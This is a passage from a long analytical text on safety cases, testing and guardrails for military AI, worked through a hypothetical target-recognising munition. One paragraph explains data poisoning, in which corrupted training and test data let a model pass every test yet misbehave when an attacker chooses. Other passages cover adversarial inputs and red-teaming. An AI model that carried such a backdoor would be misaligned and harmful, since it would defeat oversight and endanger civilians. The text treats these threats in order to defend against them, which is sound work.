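The standard covers mishaps, which are events that cause unintentional death, injury, illness or damage. It ranks the severity of a possible mishap in four categories. The highest, "catastrophic", includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more. It ranks probability in five levels, from "frequent" to "improbable" (generally less than one in a million), and has a sixth level for hazards that the designers have eliminated. A matrix combines severity and probability into a risk level. A hazard that could kill someone counts as High risk if it is occasional or more frequent, Serious if it is remote and Medium if it is improbable, so the risk is at least Medium unless the designers eliminate the hazard.

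The invented munition's risk level depends on whether people count wrong strikes per munition or across the fleet. A wrong strike on 1 flight in 1,000 is unlikely for any single munition, which suggests a probability level of "remote" and a Serious risk. But an army that launches 5,000 of them should expect about five wrong strikes. The standard classes a mishap that will occur several times across a fleet as "occasional", which makes the risk High.

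The standard also ranks remedies by effectiveness. Designers should remove a hazard if they can, and otherwise change the design, add protective devices or add warnings. Procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone when a mishap could kill. Telling crews in the manual to look out for buses would therefore be a poor remedy for the recogniser's errors.

The standard treats software differently because engineers cannot estimate its chance of failure from past breakdowns as they can for a pump. Instead, it combines the severity of the possible mishap with how much control the software has. The five control categories are autonomous, semi-autonomous, redundant fault tolerant, influential and no safety impact.

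A recogniser that can fire without approval belongs in the autonomous category if nothing else can detect its errors and intervene. A separate runtime monitor with enough time to stop the strike could move it to semi-autonomous. If an operator approves each strike, the developer might argue for the third category, in which a person or another device must complete the software's command. But that category also requires redundant, independent safeguards for every hazardous condition. An operator who has a few seconds and sees only the munition's own picture hardly provides that, so semi-autonomous seems the fairer label. The third category also covers software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, so it could include a program that recommends targets to a staff, if independent safeguards exist.

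Because a wrong strike can kill, the top two categories both require the most demanding checks. The programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. The third category drops only the code analysis, so whether the operator counts as a safeguard makes little difference to the required checks.

These checks suit handwritten software better than a neural network. A reviewer can find no fault in the code that runs the network, while the numbers learned in training still make it mistake tractors for tanks. Slides from a 2018 National Defense Industrial Association conference describe a cautious way to avoid this difficulty, which is to set the probability of software failure to 1 in a fault tree when no analysis or assurance rationale supports a lower figure. For the munition, engineers would assume that the recogniser flags every civilian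 vehicle. Even with 20 such vehicles and an operator who rejects nine in ten wrong requests, about one flight in six would lead to a wrong strike. Without good evidence for the recogniser, the army could launch only where there were almost no civilians.

### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The British Ministry of Defence has a directive specifically for AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), which it calls the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the ministry promises to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

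JSP 936 applies to every defence project that includes AI, from logistics to weapons. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. The ministry does not publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver safely, but thinks it much more likely that a concept can be. The policy therefore does not rule out the munition's no-approval setting in advance. The team would have to show how people keep what the ministry calls meaningful human control, if necessary by changing the weapon or the larger system around it.

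The cover note describes the directive as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is candid, and probably sensible for an ammunition forecast, but it leaves open whether a team can field a weapon before meeting the requirement.

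Outsiders can see only part of the method because Part 2 of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not currently public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a research project with the ministry's laboratory, Dstl. The ministry's guidance for industry is more accessible. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it calls for "system cards", which record the risks and setting of a whole system, because a description of the model alone gives too little context. This fits Adelard's advice, and it would mean assessing the munition's operator and camera as well as its recogniser.

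### Who may set the acceptable rate

MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. It specifies who must sign for a risk but sets no upper limit on that risk. High and Serious risks also require the agreement of a "user representative" of equal rank, who represents the forces that will use the weapon when it enters service. Nobody in the procedure represents the people who live where the weapon is used.

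Khlaaf and Myers West think this kind of decision belongs to the public. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found risk analysis. Starr held that accepting a risk involves a society's values, so in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring it. For nuclear power he proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to everyday risks that people already accept. Khlaaf and Myers West want bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and judges to set such thresholds for AI, and they admit that this can take years or decades.

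The proposal works less well for weapons than for power stations, because most people under a munition cannot vote in the country that launches it, while people who live near a reactor can vote for the legislature that regulates it. A parliament might well choose a rate that protects its own soldiers and accepts more deaths among foreigners. It would still be a better judge than the manufacturer, because it isn't selling the weapon and has to defend the figure in public. Khlaaf and Myers West recognise part of this difficulty, since they also want governing bodies to decide who is owed safety.

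An army could instead take its rate from the present performance of its crews and require the munition to do no worse. Lee and colleagues say such comparisons are common for AI systems, but warn that the older system or the people used as a baseline were often never formally certified. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This goes too far where an army must choose between a crew and a munition, but the crew might itself be killing too many civilians. Requiring the munition both to stay below a fixed ceiling and to do better than the crews would deal with both problems.

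Whoever sets the acceptable rate of wrong strikes should do so before the test results arrive. Otherwise, if the munition makes 1 wrong strike in 300, there will be strong pressure to declare that rate acceptable. An approved rate also does not permit an attacker to hit civilians up to that number. The law still requires the attacker to call off a strike once it becomes clear that the target is a civilian bus.

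### Lawful but unwanted harm

Suppose a tank is parked 40 metres from a farmhouse. The commander expects that a strike may kill someone in the farmhouse, judges in good faith that this harm would not be excessive, and orders the attack. The munition hits the tank and a farmer dies. The strike may have been lawful and the munition worked, but nobody wanted the farmer to die.

It is unclear whether the death counts as a mishap under MIL-STD-882E. It was unintentional in that it was not the aim, but it was a foreseen result of a planned attack. The standard expressly counts environmental damage from planned events as a mishap but has no equivalent sentence for deaths.

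According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Change 1 adds a definition of civilian harm that covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects in military operations, whether or not the attack was lawful. It also lists measures against civilian harm as examples of the requirements that programmes must identify and write into a system's specifications. The Pentagon plan behind the change mentioned features such as a way to make a weapon harmless, a planned abort after launch and an adjustable yield. Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap, so the revision affects what designers have to build more directly than how they count deaths.

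One reason to count the farmer's death in the safety claim is that the harm to him is the same as if the recogniser had mistaken his house for a tank. Leaving him out would also tempt developers to describe embarrassing deaths as lawful. But counting him would make the total depend on decisions the munition's makers do not control. The same munition would look more dangerous if a commander used it in villages rather than in open country.

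It seems best to keep two claims. The first limits how often the munition strikes something it should not, and the farmer's death does not count towards that limit. The second is that the blast stays within the limits given to the commander, because the judgement about proportionality depends on them. If fragments reached 40 metres and the manual gave a shorter range, the farmer's death is evidence against the second claim. The army should record such deaths in any case, since a weapon can meet both claims and still kill more civilians than a smaller warhead would.

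When the munition can strike without approval, the commander can only judge the area as a whole before launch, and nobody judges the particular tank beside the particular farmhouse. The safety case would therefore have to show that the expected harm is limited for every strike the munition might make there, which is far more demanding.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft's recent safety case had failed to identify the danger that leaking fuel could ignite near a hot-air duct.

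In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case that left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". Officials at the ministry and their independent adviser, QinetiQ, accepted it. People at all three organisations assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

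This is the most damaging evidence against safety cases, because every safeguard against the failure was in place on paper, including an independent adviser. The same could happen with the munition. After two years without incident in the setting where operators approve each strike, people might assume that the weapon was safe anyway and treat the safety case for the other setting as a formality, even though the operators might be the reason there were no incidents.

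Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written in-house, so that they would help people think about danger. Lee and colleagues instead propose software that would help developers build the case and update it with each test, a second tool that an outside body would use to check it, and a registry that would preserve every approved version. Such tools could flag an unclassified hazard, but they could also keep adding new data to a bad argument. Lee and colleagues try their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, which is little evidence of how it would work under the pressures of a weapons programme.

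Language models may make the problem worse. Adelard mentions generating safety cases as one possible use for them, and a document that takes almost no effort to write can easily grow longer than anyone will read. A better sign of quality than length is whether the case has changed the system or its use. Under the short case above, the permitted traffic would have fallen from 2,000 civilian vehicles to 20, and the crew would have had to confirm that the tanks were still there.

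### The charge of safety co-option

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and organisations concerned with "AI safety" of taking terms from safety engineering and stripping them of their meaning. In engineering, safety means preventing harm from a particular system in a particular setting, but in AI the word often refers to a model's general capabilities or to whether it follows human intentions. They fear that military officials will hear familiar terms, assume that the familiar standards apply, and approve dangerous systems.

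The critics say that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set a target for a model's robustness, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target others have already set. Other developers propose to argue that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a number. The critics also object to general benchmarks, because a model's score on puzzles is a poor guide to how well it will select targets. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design for particular uses.

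The criticism of the language is convincing, and anyone can check it against the companies' documents. Showing that a model will not cause catastrophe does not establish how often the munition hits buses. There is less support for the further claim that this language is lowering the thresholds for real weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West cite reported failures of Israeli targeting systems in Gaza and the Pentagon's choice to evaluate language models by their capabilities, but they do not identify a weapon that passed review because someone had redefined "safety case". Assaad and Dorsey also see developers of military AI bypassing established systems engineering, but they attribute this to a preference for speed and scale.

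The older thresholds are also less firm than the critique implies. MIL-STD-882E lets a programme manager skip the most demanding software checks if the programme records a High risk and an authority formally accepts it. An official could therefore field a badly tested recogniser under the traditional standard without using the language of AI safety, though there would be a record of who accepted the risk.

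Developers can fairly reply that a general-purpose model has no single use when they release it, so they can make claims only about the model. Those claims may support part of a larger safety case. The organisation that builds the model into a weapon or a headquarters system must still argue that this use is safe, addressing its particular hazards and the rate at which they occur.

Lee and colleagues (2026) answer part of the criticism by keeping the traditional definition of a safety case and tying it to a context of use. They argue that the traditional approach is insufficient on its own for modern AI, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it, often have no settled right answers to test it against, and may depend on a supplier who changes the model without notice. All three problems affect a language model that drafts battle plans. They affect the munition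 much less, because its recogniser has one task and a fixed version, and whether a vehicle is a tank has a definite answer. Developers of such weapons therefore have little excuse for lowering the engineering standard.

The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, argues that the lack of evidence strongly supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous testing can provide sufficient assurance. A moratorium would be excessive for software that schedules ammunition trucks, but for a munition that strikes without approval, it would add little to the ordinary rule that a weapon without an adequate safety case stays out of service.

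## How much testing can show

Several claims in the munition's safety case are numerical, such as no more than one wrong strike in 1,000 flights. Demonstrating rates this low takes many tests, and the number needed is easy to calculate.

### Counting faultless trials

Suppose the munition makes a wrong strike with probability p on each flight, and one flight has no effect on the next. It completes a flight without a wrong strike with probability 1 − p, and completes n flights in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Even a dangerous munition can get through a short test by luck. If testers want to limit the chance of that to 5 per cent, they need enough flights to bring (1 − p)^n down to 0.05 for a munition exactly at the permitted rate. Taking logarithms gives

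n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995 flights. When p is small, n is close to 3 divided by p, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many flights.

Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence, which means that a munition that breaks the limit would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that a munition that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how safe the munition was reasonably thought to be before the test.

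The table applies the formula to the short safety case for the munition, plus a limit of 1 in 10,000 for comparison.

| Failure | Highest permitted rate | Faultless trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves a wrong request | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Recogniser mislabels a civilian vehicle, with an operator approving strikes | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| Munition makes a wrong strike on a flight | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
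| Recogniser mislabels a civilian vehicle, without approval | 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 |
| A stricter limit on wrong strikes per flight | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Recogniser mislabels a civilian vehicle, without approval and with the tanks possibly gone | 1 in 20,000 | 59,914 |

The formula can also start from the number of tests. If an army can afford 60 live firings and none results in a wrong strike, that shows only that the rate of wrong strikes is below about 4.9 per cent. If the army later launches 5,000 munitions, almost 250 could still strike wrongly.

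A strict test also rejects good weapons. A munition whose true rate of wrong strikes is 1 in 2,000 flights, half the limit, would have only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 flights without one. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need about 4,700 flights, and they have to choose that rule before they start. Otherwise the developer could ask for a few more flights after every failure until the result looked acceptable.

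### Trials that resemble one another

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions are a fair sample of those the munition will meet in use.

Suppose the army carries out its 60 firings at six sites, ten at each, and the outcome depends entirely on the site, because the same parked vehicles in the same light either confuse the recogniser every time or never do. The ten firings at each site then count as one trial, so 60 faultless firings amount to six faultless trials, which show only that the failure rate is below about 39 per cent. This is an extreme case, but photographs have the same problem, since ten pictures of one bus from a single pass are much closer to one trial than to ten.

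Getting a fair sample is even harder, because nobody has a list of future battles to draw from at random, as a pollster can from a list of voters. Crews will launch the munition wherever the fighting is. Families may flee along a road that was empty the week before, in overloaded vehicles unlike any in the test photographs. The enemy will also learn where the munition performs badly and will have good reason to fight there.

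The munition itself may also change. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that a model's performance changes every time developers retrain it, generally by an amount they cannot predict. Strictly speaking, testers would therefore have to restart the count of faultless flights with each new version.

### The limits for life-critical software

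In 1993, Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the reliability of the most critical software. They considered systems such as aircraft controls, for which designers want a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion on a mission of one to ten hours. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would expect to run a single copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see it fail once.

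One way to avoid such long tests is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for an aircraft once 23 faults had been removed, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years to reveal the last of them. The extrapolation is even weaker for machine learning. A programmer who corrects one line of code has some idea of what else the change affects, but retraining an image recogniser on pictures of a bus it got wrong may also change how it classifies tractors.

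Separate teams can write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion inputs. However, people who solve the same problem tend to find the same parts difficult. In an experiment cited by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An experiment can expose fairly common shared failures, but it cannot rule out rare ones. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could watch them for 100 years and probably not see a joint failure.

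The requirement for the munition is much less strict. One wrong strike in 1,000 half-hour flights is about two in 1,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli class as low reliability, and 3,000 flights take only 1,500 hours of flight time. An army therefore cannot use their argument about test duration to justify leaving such a claim untested. The argument would apply if a government held a weapon to civil aviation standards.

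Their point about independence matters at any level of reliability. According to the table, 598 civilian vehicles and 29 planted errors could establish the two rates that together keep wrong strikes below about 1 flight in 1,000 when an operator approves each strike. That is much less testing than 2,995 flights, but it is enough only if the operator's errors are unrelated to the recogniser's, which the safety case already gave reason to doubt. To check that, testers would have to show operators the recogniser's own mistakes, which are scarce if the recogniser works well.

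Later work on software reliability is similarly cautious. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

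### Rare targets and flattering scores

A recogniser can meet its specification and still raise mostly false alerts, as the first calculation for the munition showed, and an ordinary test score can hide this. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the munition's search area, of which 20 are armoured and 980 are civilian. If the recogniser finds 95 per cent of the armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian ones, it raises 19 correct alerts and about 20 false ones.

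In this situation, the recogniser scores very differently on the usual measures. Accuracy is the share of all vehicles that it labels correctly. Recall is the share of the armoured vehicles it finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Developers often test on about equal numbers of each class, which gives them plenty of examples of both. The table compares such a test with the search area.

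| | Test with 500 armoured and 500 civilian vehicles | Search area with 20 armoured and 980 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles found | 475 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | 10 | about 20 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| Precision | 97.9% | 49% |

The recogniser hasn't changed, and its accuracy is slightly higher in the search area, yet half its alerts are now wrong. A broken recogniser that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 98 per cent. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives a more extreme example of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be useless despite being right 99.99999 per cent of the time.

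Combining the measures into a single score doesn't solve the problem. The F1 score, a common choice, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and gives them equal weight. In the search area the recogniser scores about 0.65. A more cautious recogniser that found only 10 of the 20 tanks, but raised one false alert in every two such areas, would also score about 0.65, even though the risk to the people on the road would be very different. The guidebook therefore calls for testers to check that the measure the developers optimised reflects what matters to the mission, and warns that a wrong measure can be more harmful than none.

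Developers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing the confidence score that triggers an alert. To make 95 per cent of its alerts correct in this search area while still finding 19 tanks, the recogniser would have to cut its false alerts from one civilian vehicle in 50 to about one in 1,000. If half the tanks then drove away, even that rate would be too high. A test report should therefore state the mix of vehicles it assumes and show how precision changes as targets become rarer.

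Unbalanced training data can also make matters worse. The guidebook describes "giraffing", in which a model sees giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training data had too many giraffes and too few pictures without them. A recogniser trained on a collection full of tanks might similarly mistake farm machinery for tanks.

Even a correct precision figure describes only one component. The American think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with how a system performs in operation. For example, a correct alert does not help the commander if it arrives after the tank has moved behind a school.

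### When conditions change

Distribution shift can come from a change in how often the munition meets familiar conditions, or from conditions that its developers never covered.

Snow is an example of the first kind. Suppose the munition makes a wrong strike on 1 flight in 2,000 over dry ground and on 1 flight in 50 over snow. If 1 per cent of the test flights are over snow, the average is about 1 wrong strike in 1,400 flights, well within the limit. In a winter campaign with snow on 60 per cent of flights, the average rises to about 1 in 80, because snow is far more common there than it was in the tests.

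The remedy is to test each condition separately and recalculate the average for the campaign the army expects. This is expensive, because ten kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather make 40 combinations, and 2,995 flights for each would come to about 120,000. An army that can't afford this might approve the munition only for the few combinations it has tested properly.

No such recalculation is possible for unfamiliar conditions, because nobody knows the error rate there. A model learns whatever patterns best separate the examples it has seen, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on churned mud, the recogniser may have partly learned to recognise mud. It would then do well on test pictures from the same exercise but could mistake a tractor in a wet field for a tank.

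Testers have some tools for catching a model that relies on irrelevant features before it is fielded. A saliency map, for example, shows which parts of a picture most affect the output. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends such diagnostics because the test cases are few compared with all possible inputs, so a model can do well on them by chance. If the map for a picture of a tank highlights the mud around it, testers have found a fault that the test score did not show. A map that highlights the turret is encouraging, but it is evidence about only that picture.

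Once a munition is in use, software can compare recent images from its camera with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ too much. To supply those images, the munition would need recording and transmitting equipment that no single mission requires. The guidebook suggests telling designers about this early so that they can weigh its cost. An alarm shows only that the images have changed, so somebody still has to check whether the software's errors have changed too.

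The most realistic data come from combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that policymakers who are unsure what AI weapons can do may seek out conflicts in which to test them. A state that treats wartime use as testing also exposes civilians to a weapon whose error rate it does not yet know.

### An enemy who wants the system to fail

Random trials estimate how often the recogniser fails by accident, not how often it will fail when an enemy is trying to defeat it. If one picture in 10 million misleads the recogniser, testers who sample at random will almost certainly never find it, but an enemy can search for it and then use it repeatedly.

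The Department of Defense's guidebook describes machine learning models as brittle, meaning that small changes in the input, even ones too slight for a person to notice, can produce a very different output. Developers can train a model to do better in the worst case, but this usually lowers its average performance. A buyer who compares recognition systems only by their average score will therefore tend to choose the more fragile one.

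Decoys and camouflage can endanger civilians indirectly. In the earlier example of an area with 20 armoured vehicles among 1,000, if camouflage cuts the share of them that the recogniser finds from 95 to 40 per cent, it will raise 8 correct alerts and the same 20 or so false ones, so precision will fall from 49 to 29 per cent. The recogniser is no more likely to flag any given civilian vehicle, but a munition that strikes the first vehicle flagged will now hit a civilian vehicle more than two times in three, because there are fewer detectable armoured vehicles for it to hit instead. If the developers respond by making the recogniser more sensitive, it will flag more civilian vehicles as well.

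An enemy may also interfere during development by data poisoning, which means manipulating the data that developers use to train or test a model. If the test pictures come from the same corrupted collection as the training pictures, the model may pass every test and misbehave only in circumstances the attacker chose. The best protection is to know where each picture came from and to test on a separate collection that the developers never handled. It also helps to keep a record that links each fielded model to its data. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, point out that without one, a programme may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from poisoned data, a compromised model or an ordinary software attack.

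Red-teaming is testing by people who try to make the system fail. Unlike random trials, it deliberately searches for the worst case. A single failure that a red team can reproduce disproves any claim that the failure cannot happen, however many tests the system has passed. A red team's failure to find anything is much harder to interpret, because the system might be robust or the team might have had too little time or access to the model. A useful report therefore states the team's skills, time, budget and access, so that a reviewer can compare them with what a hostile state could devote to an attack.

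Red-teaming does not show how often a system will fail in use. If the team defeats the recogniser in 30 of 40 attempts, an army cannot conclude that 75 per cent of flights will go wrong, because it doesn't know how often an enemy will try. The safety case should give a rate for accidental errors and state separately what an attacker would need in order to cause an error.

### What simulation can show

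A simulator can fly the munition 100,000 times over simulated villages without endangering anyone. In a study on autonomy, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed that testers simulate thousands of cases, measure the results statistically, and then check in the real world whether the system behaves as the simulation predicted, especially in unusual cases near the limits of its performance. The Department of Defense's guidebook quotes the study.

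The most faithful simulations run the weapon's actual software in real time and feed it what its sensors would report. Simplified software may miss important failures, and even small errors in timing can change how a learned model behaves. According to the guidebook, to run these simulations the government must have bought the rights to the software and must keep people who know how to use it.

If all 100,000 simulated flights are faultless, the formula gives a wrong-strike rate below about 1 in 33,000, but only for the conditions the simulator reproduces. Suppose that on 2 per cent of real flights the munition meets something the simulator leaves out, such as smoke from burning tyres, and makes a wrong strike on one in ten of those flights. The real rate is then at least 1 in 500, and running more simulated flights would not reveal it.

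Testers therefore have to validate the simulator. The basic method is to run the same scenario in the simulator and on a range and compare the results. Agreement on easy cases proves little, so the comparison needs to include cases where the simulator predicts that the system will fail. If it predicts that low sun on a white bus causes a false alert, testers can check by parking an empty white bus at the right angle. They should also compare real and synthetic images statistically, which may reveal fine differences in texture that a person would overlook but a recogniser can react to. They can also build several simulators of increasing detail and use the slow, detailed ones to check the fast ones.

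All these checks depend on live data. According to the guidebook, existing methods cannot validate a simulator where there are no live data and the system's behaviour can change abruptly. This rules out validation for many of the conditions armies most want to simulate, such as a large attack by an enemy whose equipment they have never faced.

Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by an international campaign at the March 2026 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, goes further. It argues that "realistic simulations" can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that more complex systems could not reliably be tested this way. The campaign is right about certification, but deterministic systems can be unpredictable too. The munition's recogniser could give the same answer to the same picture every time and still be unpredictable, because nobody knows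 which pictures it will see. The objection also applies less to finding faults than to ruling them out. When a simulated failure recurs on the range, testers have found a real fault, however complex the weapon is. Simulation is most useful for choosing which few live trials to run, and this use is compatible with Cummings's case for physical test ranges.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property. Such a proof can cover every possible input, whereas testing samples the system's behaviour.

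Formal proof works best on small, handwritten programs, such as the part of a munition's software that keeps it inside its search area. An engineer could specify that the munition never dives while its reported position is outside the area, and a computer could check this for every combination of position, speed and command. No number of test flights could give the same assurance. However, the proof covers only the reported position. If jamming shifts that position two kilometres west of the true one, the munition may strike outside the area even though the proven property still holds.

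The main difficulty in proving that a learned recogniser is safe is stating the property to be proved. A designer would like to prove that the recogniser never labels a civilian bus as armoured, but this requires a mathematical definition of every image that shows a civilian bus. If anyone had such a definition, they could use it in place of the recogniser. Researchers instead prove narrower properties, for example that no change below a certain size to the pixels of one picture will alter its label. Such a proof does not extend to other pictures, including one of the same bus covered in mud.

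Size also limits what can be proved about a network. The Department of Defense's guidebook reports that a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. According to the guidebook, networks of that size are useful in some safety-critical applications, but those behind language models are orders of magnitude larger. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers, so a proven margin can be slightly wrong on real hardware.

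For the munition, it makes sense to prove what engineers can define exactly, such as the rules about area and time, and to test what they can't, such as recognizing vehicles. The guidebook suggests a similar division for simulation, with a detailed simulation of the simple component that supervises the learned one and a rougher simulation of the learned component.

### What the Pentagon asks of testers

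The Pentagon distinguishes developmental testing, which engineers do while building a system, from operational testing, which checks whether ordinary units can use it effectively in realistic conditions. CSIAC (2025), an information centre for the Pentagon's technical staff, says that instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks describe how.

The most important requirements for operational tests are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems and focuses on models that, like the munition's recogniser, learn from labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI, such as a language model that drafts battle plans, or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The Pentagon intends to extend the manual to these when methods for testing them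 have matured.

The manual separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and use the second, confusingly called validation data, to adjust it during development. Developers and testers share the third to check the finished model. Testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, from developers, and it shares no examples with the other three. This set must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data, so that testers can see how the model performs when conditions change.

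This addresses several of the problems above. Secret test data prevent a developer from tuning the model to the test, although this protection weakens if testers keep telling developers which pictures the model got wrong. The manual expects the independent test set to grow over time, which helps. It also requires testing against data poisoning and attempts to deceive the model, and it requires plans for detecting when the data in use have drifted from the training data. Test organisations must have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications.

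In practice, testers may not get access to the learned model. The Department of Defense's guidebook, published two months later, acknowledges that on some systems the government cannot even query the model by itself. Testers then have to look for typical machine-learning failures by testing the weapon as a whole, without seeing inside it. The guidebook also states that traditional, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It noted that no official guidance yet explained how to do the required checks on training data, and that nobody had published standards for accrediting learned models. The Department of Defense (2025) followed this in September 2025 with a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems.

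The manual lists measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but it sets no single pass mark for all systems and leaves each programme to adapt the measures to its mission. That is reasonable, since one would make no sense for both a mine detector and a munition, but the programme office then has to know which measures and scores to require.

Lugo and Davis examined whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software give such an office enough guidance. They traced two imaginary programmes through the planning stage. One recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, with a person making the decision. The other is conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each, they rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. The ordinary rules were generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting system, guidance was explicit on testing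 but only partial on data, security and traceability, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight.

Testing is rated good, but the core rules on software acquisition and testing are less specific about when to accept an AI system. For example, they give less detail on how to set a standard for performance that varies or how to test across changing conditions. Those details come from supplementary guidance by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A team that overlooks this guidance may use methods suited to conventional software, where one successful run of a test case is usually enough.

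The study relied on documents and did not observe real programmes, and one analyst assigned all the ratings. Its list of documents does not include Manual 5000.101, so the study may understate what the rules now require of testers. The manual would not remove the main difficulty, however, because a team can satisfy it with a weak acceptance criterion. For example, a contract could easily state that "the recogniser shall achieve 95 per cent accuracy", but the broken recogniser that never flags anything would meet that criterion in the search area. A better criterion for the munition would limit wrong strikes to 1 in 1,000 flights, at 95 per cent confidence, in each approved combination of terrain and weather. It would also state the mix of vehicles and require test data that the developer had never seen.

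## Built-in limits on where, when and against what a system may act

Testing leaves some doubt about how often a recogniser will be wrong, especially in untested conditions, but designers can still limit the damage an error does. If the hypothetical munition cannot dive outside its search area, a village beyond the boundary is safe from it however badly the recogniser performs. Engineers call such a constraint a guardrail. It has to hold even when the learned component is wrong, so it can't depend on that component's output.

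### What each limit restricts

An area limit keeps the munition away from places the crew did not mean to attack and reduces the number of civilians it can encounter. The original search area held 2,000 civilian vehicles in 100 square kilometres. If they were spread evenly, one square kilometre would hold 20, the most that the short safety case allowed. A crew that had already located the tanks could therefore meet that condition by setting a smaller search area. Testers can prove the software rule and also fly unarmed munitions at the boundary from every direction, in strong wind and with the satellite signal disturbed.

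A time limit reduces the risk that a munition acts on outdated information. If the limit is 30 minutes, a car travelling at 60 km/h could enter the area from 30 km away, so the crew has to watch the roads that far out to know what might drive in. With a five-minute limit, they only have to watch 5 km. Testers can check the munition's timer against a separate clock. They should also restart the main computer in mid-flight, because a timer that resets with it could give the munition another 30 minutes.

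Limits on target type are only as reliable as the measurements they depend on. A warship's gun can be set to fire only at objects that radar shows approaching faster than any airliner, which also excludes buses and fishing boats. For the munition, "armoured vehicles only" is not a guardrail, because it relies on the recogniser to classify vehicles as armoured. With a laser rangefinder, software could apply a cruder check by calculating a vehicle's length from its distance and its size in the image, and refusing anything over 11 metres. That would exclude a 12-metre bus but not a tractor or an armoured ambulance. Testers can verify the check on parked vehicles of known length.

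The munition destroys itself when it strikes, so a limit on the number of strikes applies to the whole batch. If a crew launches 100 at once and all of them misclassify a local type of bus as a tank, every one may strike the wrong target before anybody sees the pattern. If the crew releases five at a time and examines the results before the next release, the fault can cause at most five wrong strikes before somebody has a chance to notice, though the error rate of each flight stays the same. This limit is easy to verify because a launcher that holds five munitions can't fire more than five at a time.

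An abort command can protect people who appear after the munition has begun its dive. Suppose a dive takes 12 seconds and the munition can pull out only during the first eight. The video takes two seconds to reach the operator, she needs three to react, and her command takes one to reach the munition. With that six-second delay, the abort can save a bus only if the bus comes into view in the first two seconds of the dive. Tests should measure the whole delay over a busy radio link.

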